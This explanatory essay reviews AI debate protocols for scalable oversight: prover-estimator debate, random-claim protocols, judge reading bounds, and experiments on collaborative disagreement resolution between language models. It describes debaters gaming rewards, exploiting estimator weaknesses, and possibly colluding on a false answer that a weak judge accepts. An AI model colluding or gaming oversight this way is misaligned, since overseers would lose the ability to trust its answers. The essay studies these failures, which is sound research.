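Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number is composite, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them can be so hard that a widely used form of encryption relies on the difficulty. Alice and her opponent, Bob, can both run the test, so both know that she is wrong. She splits her claim into smaller claims that the number has no factors in the first range, none in the second, and so on. Bob knows that at least one of these is false but can't tell which. Whichever range he disputes, she splits it again, and he almost certainly ends up disputing a small claim that is true.

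The researcher Beth Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after seeing it in debates between people. It can arise even when no one intends to deceive. For example, a programmer who puts all the logic of a task into one huge function has probably made mistakes, but may not know where they are any better than a reviewer does.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2024) presents protocols in which an honest debater can always win with a manageable amount of computation, but debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. For a large change to a program, they would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

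### A debater who answers only with probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed a different remedy. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each claim is to be true, starting with the original one, and never has to say where the mistake is.

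In each round, Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into parts, and Bob gives probabilities for them, including how likely they are to be true or false together. Software randomly marks each part true or false, following Bob's probabilities, and works out whether the larger claim would then hold. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. She then picks one part to be the current claim in the next round. When the claims are small enough, a person checks the one she has picked, and the person's answer is used in place of the software's result to score Bob's probability. Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes rise each round.

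Suppose Alice says that more than half of 12 studies support a drug, and in fact 8 do. She splits the claim once, into 12 claims that a person can check, one about each study. The stakes are 1 point for her original answer, 4 for the comparison between Bob's two sets of probabilities, and 16 for the human check. If Bob honestly gives her answer a probability of 100 per cent, she earns only 1 point.

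If Bob says 0 per cent instead, Alice loses that point, but Bob now has to give probabilities for the studies. If he gives honest ones, they imply that her claim is true, and she gains 4 points because she said that his 0 per cent was too low. To stay consistent with his 0 per cent, he has to say that at least 2 of the 8 supporting studies don't count. The least conspicuous way is to say that a random 2 of them fail, which leaves each at 75 per cent. Alice then picks one and says that 75 is too low. The person confirms the study, and she gains a quarter of 16 points, which is again 4. Either way, Bob loses 4 points by lying instead of 1.

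Suppose Alice's claim is false. She has split it into 12 parts that must all be true, exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives the whole claim a probability of 0 per cent and says that one part at random is false, so each part gets a probability of 11/12. These numbers are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. If she picks a part and says that 11/12 is too low, she is right 11 times in 12 and gains 1/12 of the 16 points. The remaining time she is wrong and loses 11/12 of them. Her average gain is zero, so Bob defeats the argument without finding the flaw or giving a reason.

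When opposed debaters talk freely about things a judge can't check, their confidence values are worthless. Bob's are useful because each one is about a specific claim Alice has written down, they must be consistent with each other, and a person may test the last of them. So one debater can provide confidence values alone, but only because the other has supplied the structure of an argument.

The numbers are also used differently here, to determine rewards rather than to give the judge a reason to believe either debater. Brown-Cohen and Irving's group prove that the rewards favour correct answers on average, but not that a judge can tell who is right in any single debate. The benefit comes from training Alice on those rewards.

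### The price of stability

The protocol can also reject a sound argument. Suppose Alice has a correct argument with 32 steps, all of which must hold. Bob can give the argument a 0 per cent chance of being correct by claiming that one step fails and that it is equally likely to be any of the 32. Each step then has about a 97 per cent chance of being correct. When a person confirms the step that Alice picks, she gains only 1/32 of 16 points, or half a point. She would have earned 1 point if Bob had been honest, so Bob does better by lying.

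The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires arguments to be stable. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each part's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the larger claim changes with probability at most ρε, even if the errors tend to occur together. For the 12 studies, ρ is 4, because overturning the claim requires wrong answers about at least 2 of the 8 supporting studies. For the 32 steps, ρ is 32. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, which is why they were 1, 4 and 16 in the example.

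Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results for a debate in which Alice splits claims d times. In their units, the largest stake is 1. If Alice can answer every smaller claim correctly and her splits are stable, she can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. And for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with only somewhat more computing power who keeps her average reward to at most

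(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. The second result doesn't need stability. An unstable argument may therefore cost an honest prover the debate, but it doesn't help a dishonest one.

The second result shows only that a suitable Bob exists, not that training would find him. The proof constructs him by correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could predict their errors, which requires the right answers. The bound on his size also includes a factor of 2^(3q) for splits into q parts, or about 69 billion for 12 parts, so the theory covers only splits into a few parts. The debaters also need similar abilities. In replies to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a less technical account of the protocol, Irving accepted that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

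Barnes replied there too, praising the mathematics but arguing that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of the original problem, which was to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones when both are long and fragile. This protocol rejects both, and its guarantee doesn't cover any proof in which every step has to be right. Brown-Cohen and Irving had shown that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth, but they doubted that a human judge could tell whether the evidence was independent. The later version of the paper suggests using computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on many uncertain observations. It also corrects an error in the original definition of stability. The suggested division seems sensible, though many ordinary arguments fit neither description.

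### Picking a claim at random

Li and colleagues use a simpler protocol and get a stronger guarantee for the same kind of argument. Alice splits her claim and says whether each part is true. Bob can then either show that the split is too sensitive to errors, in which case Alice loses at once, or choose one part at random for the next round.

Alice has to say which 8 of the 12 studies support the drug. If her main claim is false, at most 6 do, so at least 2 of her 8 statements are false, and Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding a false one by picking at random. If Alice relies on 50 papers out of 99, a single bad paper would overturn her claim, and Bob would have to check all 50. Bob objects to this, and Alice loses even if all 50 are sound. When some parts of an argument matter more than others, Bob picks them with unequal probabilities, which he can calculate from the rule connecting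 the parts to the main claim.

Here Bob has to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't need confidence values or an opinion about which parts are true. He also doesn't have to adapt to Alice's particular strategy, though he does in prover-estimator debate.

A single debate still proves little. If an argument has three levels with a ρ of 4 at each, Bob's guaranteed chance of catching a false claim is only 1 in 64. Repeating the debate 293 times, with one human check each time, would raise that chance to at least 99 per cent. If every split had 12 parts, checking everything would take 1,728 human checks.

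Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn about the smallest claims is to ask for human judgments. In the three-level example, being right at least 90 per cent of the time takes at least 52 questions, counting both Bob's and the judge's.

### How little a judge has to read

If Bob can find the mistake himself, the judge's share of the work shrinks dramatically. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. In their main protocol, Alice writes down the result of every step in a long computation and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads where Bob is pointing, then checks that step's result against its two inputs. For a computation with m steps, the total is at most

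log₂ m + 3.

For a computation with a trillion steps, the judge needs to read about 43 bits, 40 of which only specify where to look. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read at least about 20 bits. The paper states that 20 bits are enough however complex the question is, but by its own formula longer computations can need more.

The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob contributes only a location, but he can't supply one in the example of the large composite number. The paper doesn't establish how much a judge would have to read when the debaters' abilities are limited. A bit is also an odd measure of human effort, since a person may need a long time to understand the step Bob points to.

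### Trying it on real models

The evidence from training is thin. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, as prover and estimator on questions about long stories, with larger models in place of the human judge. Training did not make the debates more truthful. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing. Guan and Hou argue that the cause is a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can find, not just the size of the models. They may be right, but the experiment is a weak test of that claim, because the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability before training, and the researchers trained it to be calibrated instead of using the protocol's own rewards.

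*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) also gives theoretical reasons to doubt that opposed debaters always learn well. In its model, the debaters don't know the judge's standards at first and have to infer them from verdicts. In some constructed cases, debaters who each try to win never learn to give the right answers, while two who cooperate learn after a fixed number of mistakes. But if cooperating debaters would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to d times k.

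### Debaters who can change their minds

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a cooperative design in which two language models try to find the crux of their disagreement, meaning the premise or step on which it depends. The models first answer a question separately. If they disagree, each reads the other's answer and reasoning, lists every point of conflict, and says who has the better argument on each. Each model then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, restates its reasons, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high. This continues until they agree or reach five turns. A weaker model then reads both final positions and gives the answer.

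The researchers paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. None of these models is current. The models answered expert-level multiple-choice questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and the researchers kept the 620 cases in which the two models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. In the comparison debates, each model had to defend its own first answer for five rounds. In double consultancy, each model made its case without seeing the other's.

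| Judge's accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| After debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| After double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| After disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always taking the stronger model's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judge and question set, and the difference was statistically significant in 8. With GPT-4o and Claude, however, it did worse than double consultancy. When the researchers added GPT-4 as a stronger judge for that pair, disagreement resolution beat debate only with the weakest judges. Stronger judges did about three points better with debate.

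### Shared evidence or freedom to concede

Exactly one of the two answers was right, so a judge guessing between them would score 50 per cent on average. The average after debate was 49.2 per cent, so showing judges the two answers without any arguments could have produced the whole rise from 19.6 per cent.

The judges also did little checking after disagreement resolution. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the models agreed in 607 cases, and the judge accepted their answer in 605 of them, so it would have scored almost the same if it had seen only the agreed answer. Any effect the arguments had came from changing the two models' minds, not the judge's.

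A second version of the experiment shows more clearly how much the models learned from each other. The researchers dropped questions until each model in a pair started out right about half the time, so that following the stronger one would no longer help. Averaged over the 12 combinations, accuracy was then 58.8 per cent after disagreement resolution and 42.4 per cent after debate. Almost half of this 16-point gap comes from debate scoring below 50 per cent, which leaves about nine points for what the models learned from each other. Jiang and colleagues had no group of models that simply thought again, so some of those nine points may be self-correction, as in Hao and colleagues' experiment.

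Freedom to concede helps only if models give up wrong answers more readily than right ones. The published figures on how often each model kept or changed its answer imply these rates per turn:

| Model | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o conceded almost every time, whether or not it was right. Kimi was much more selective about when it conceded, and the pair that included it gained the most from the procedure. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude did so badly together that the judges were right only 38 per cent of the time, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

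The models' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Jiang and colleagues prove that disagreement resolution beats debate when the judge is weak enough, but their proof requires well-calibrated models. The four models' Brier scores, averaged over all their turns, were about 0.24 to 0.27. That is roughly what they would have scored by always saying 50 per cent, and at that level the bound in the proof guarantees nothing.

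One published transcript contains both a pointless concession and a useful objection. The puzzle is to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once, and to name the intermediate result. Claude correctly answered 3/7, since (3 + 3/7) × 7 is 24, and GPT-4o answered 6. After reading each other's reasoning, they swapped answers, and on the next turn they swapped back. On the third, GPT-4o moved to 3/7 again and Claude kept that answer, objecting that GPT-4o's working, 3 × 7 + 3, used only three of the four numbers. Anyone can check that objection in a few seconds. In the debate on the same puzzle, Claude raised it as an opponent, and the judge also chose the right answer.

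The experiment can't show whether looking for a crux made a difference, because the two procedures differed in several ways at once. Models in disagreement resolution could concede, were told to seek the truth, and had to list their conflicts. A version of debate that allowed concessions but didn't require the list would separate the effect of conceding from the effect of listing conflicts.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are trying to be honest, and consider both procedures similarly vulnerable if they aren't. Disagreement resolution looks more vulnerable, at least with judges like these. A debater rewarded for exposing a false answer still has a reason to do so when the other side lies. But if two models settle on the same false answer, through collusion or a shared mistake, neither will object, and this judge accepted all but two of the agreements it saw.
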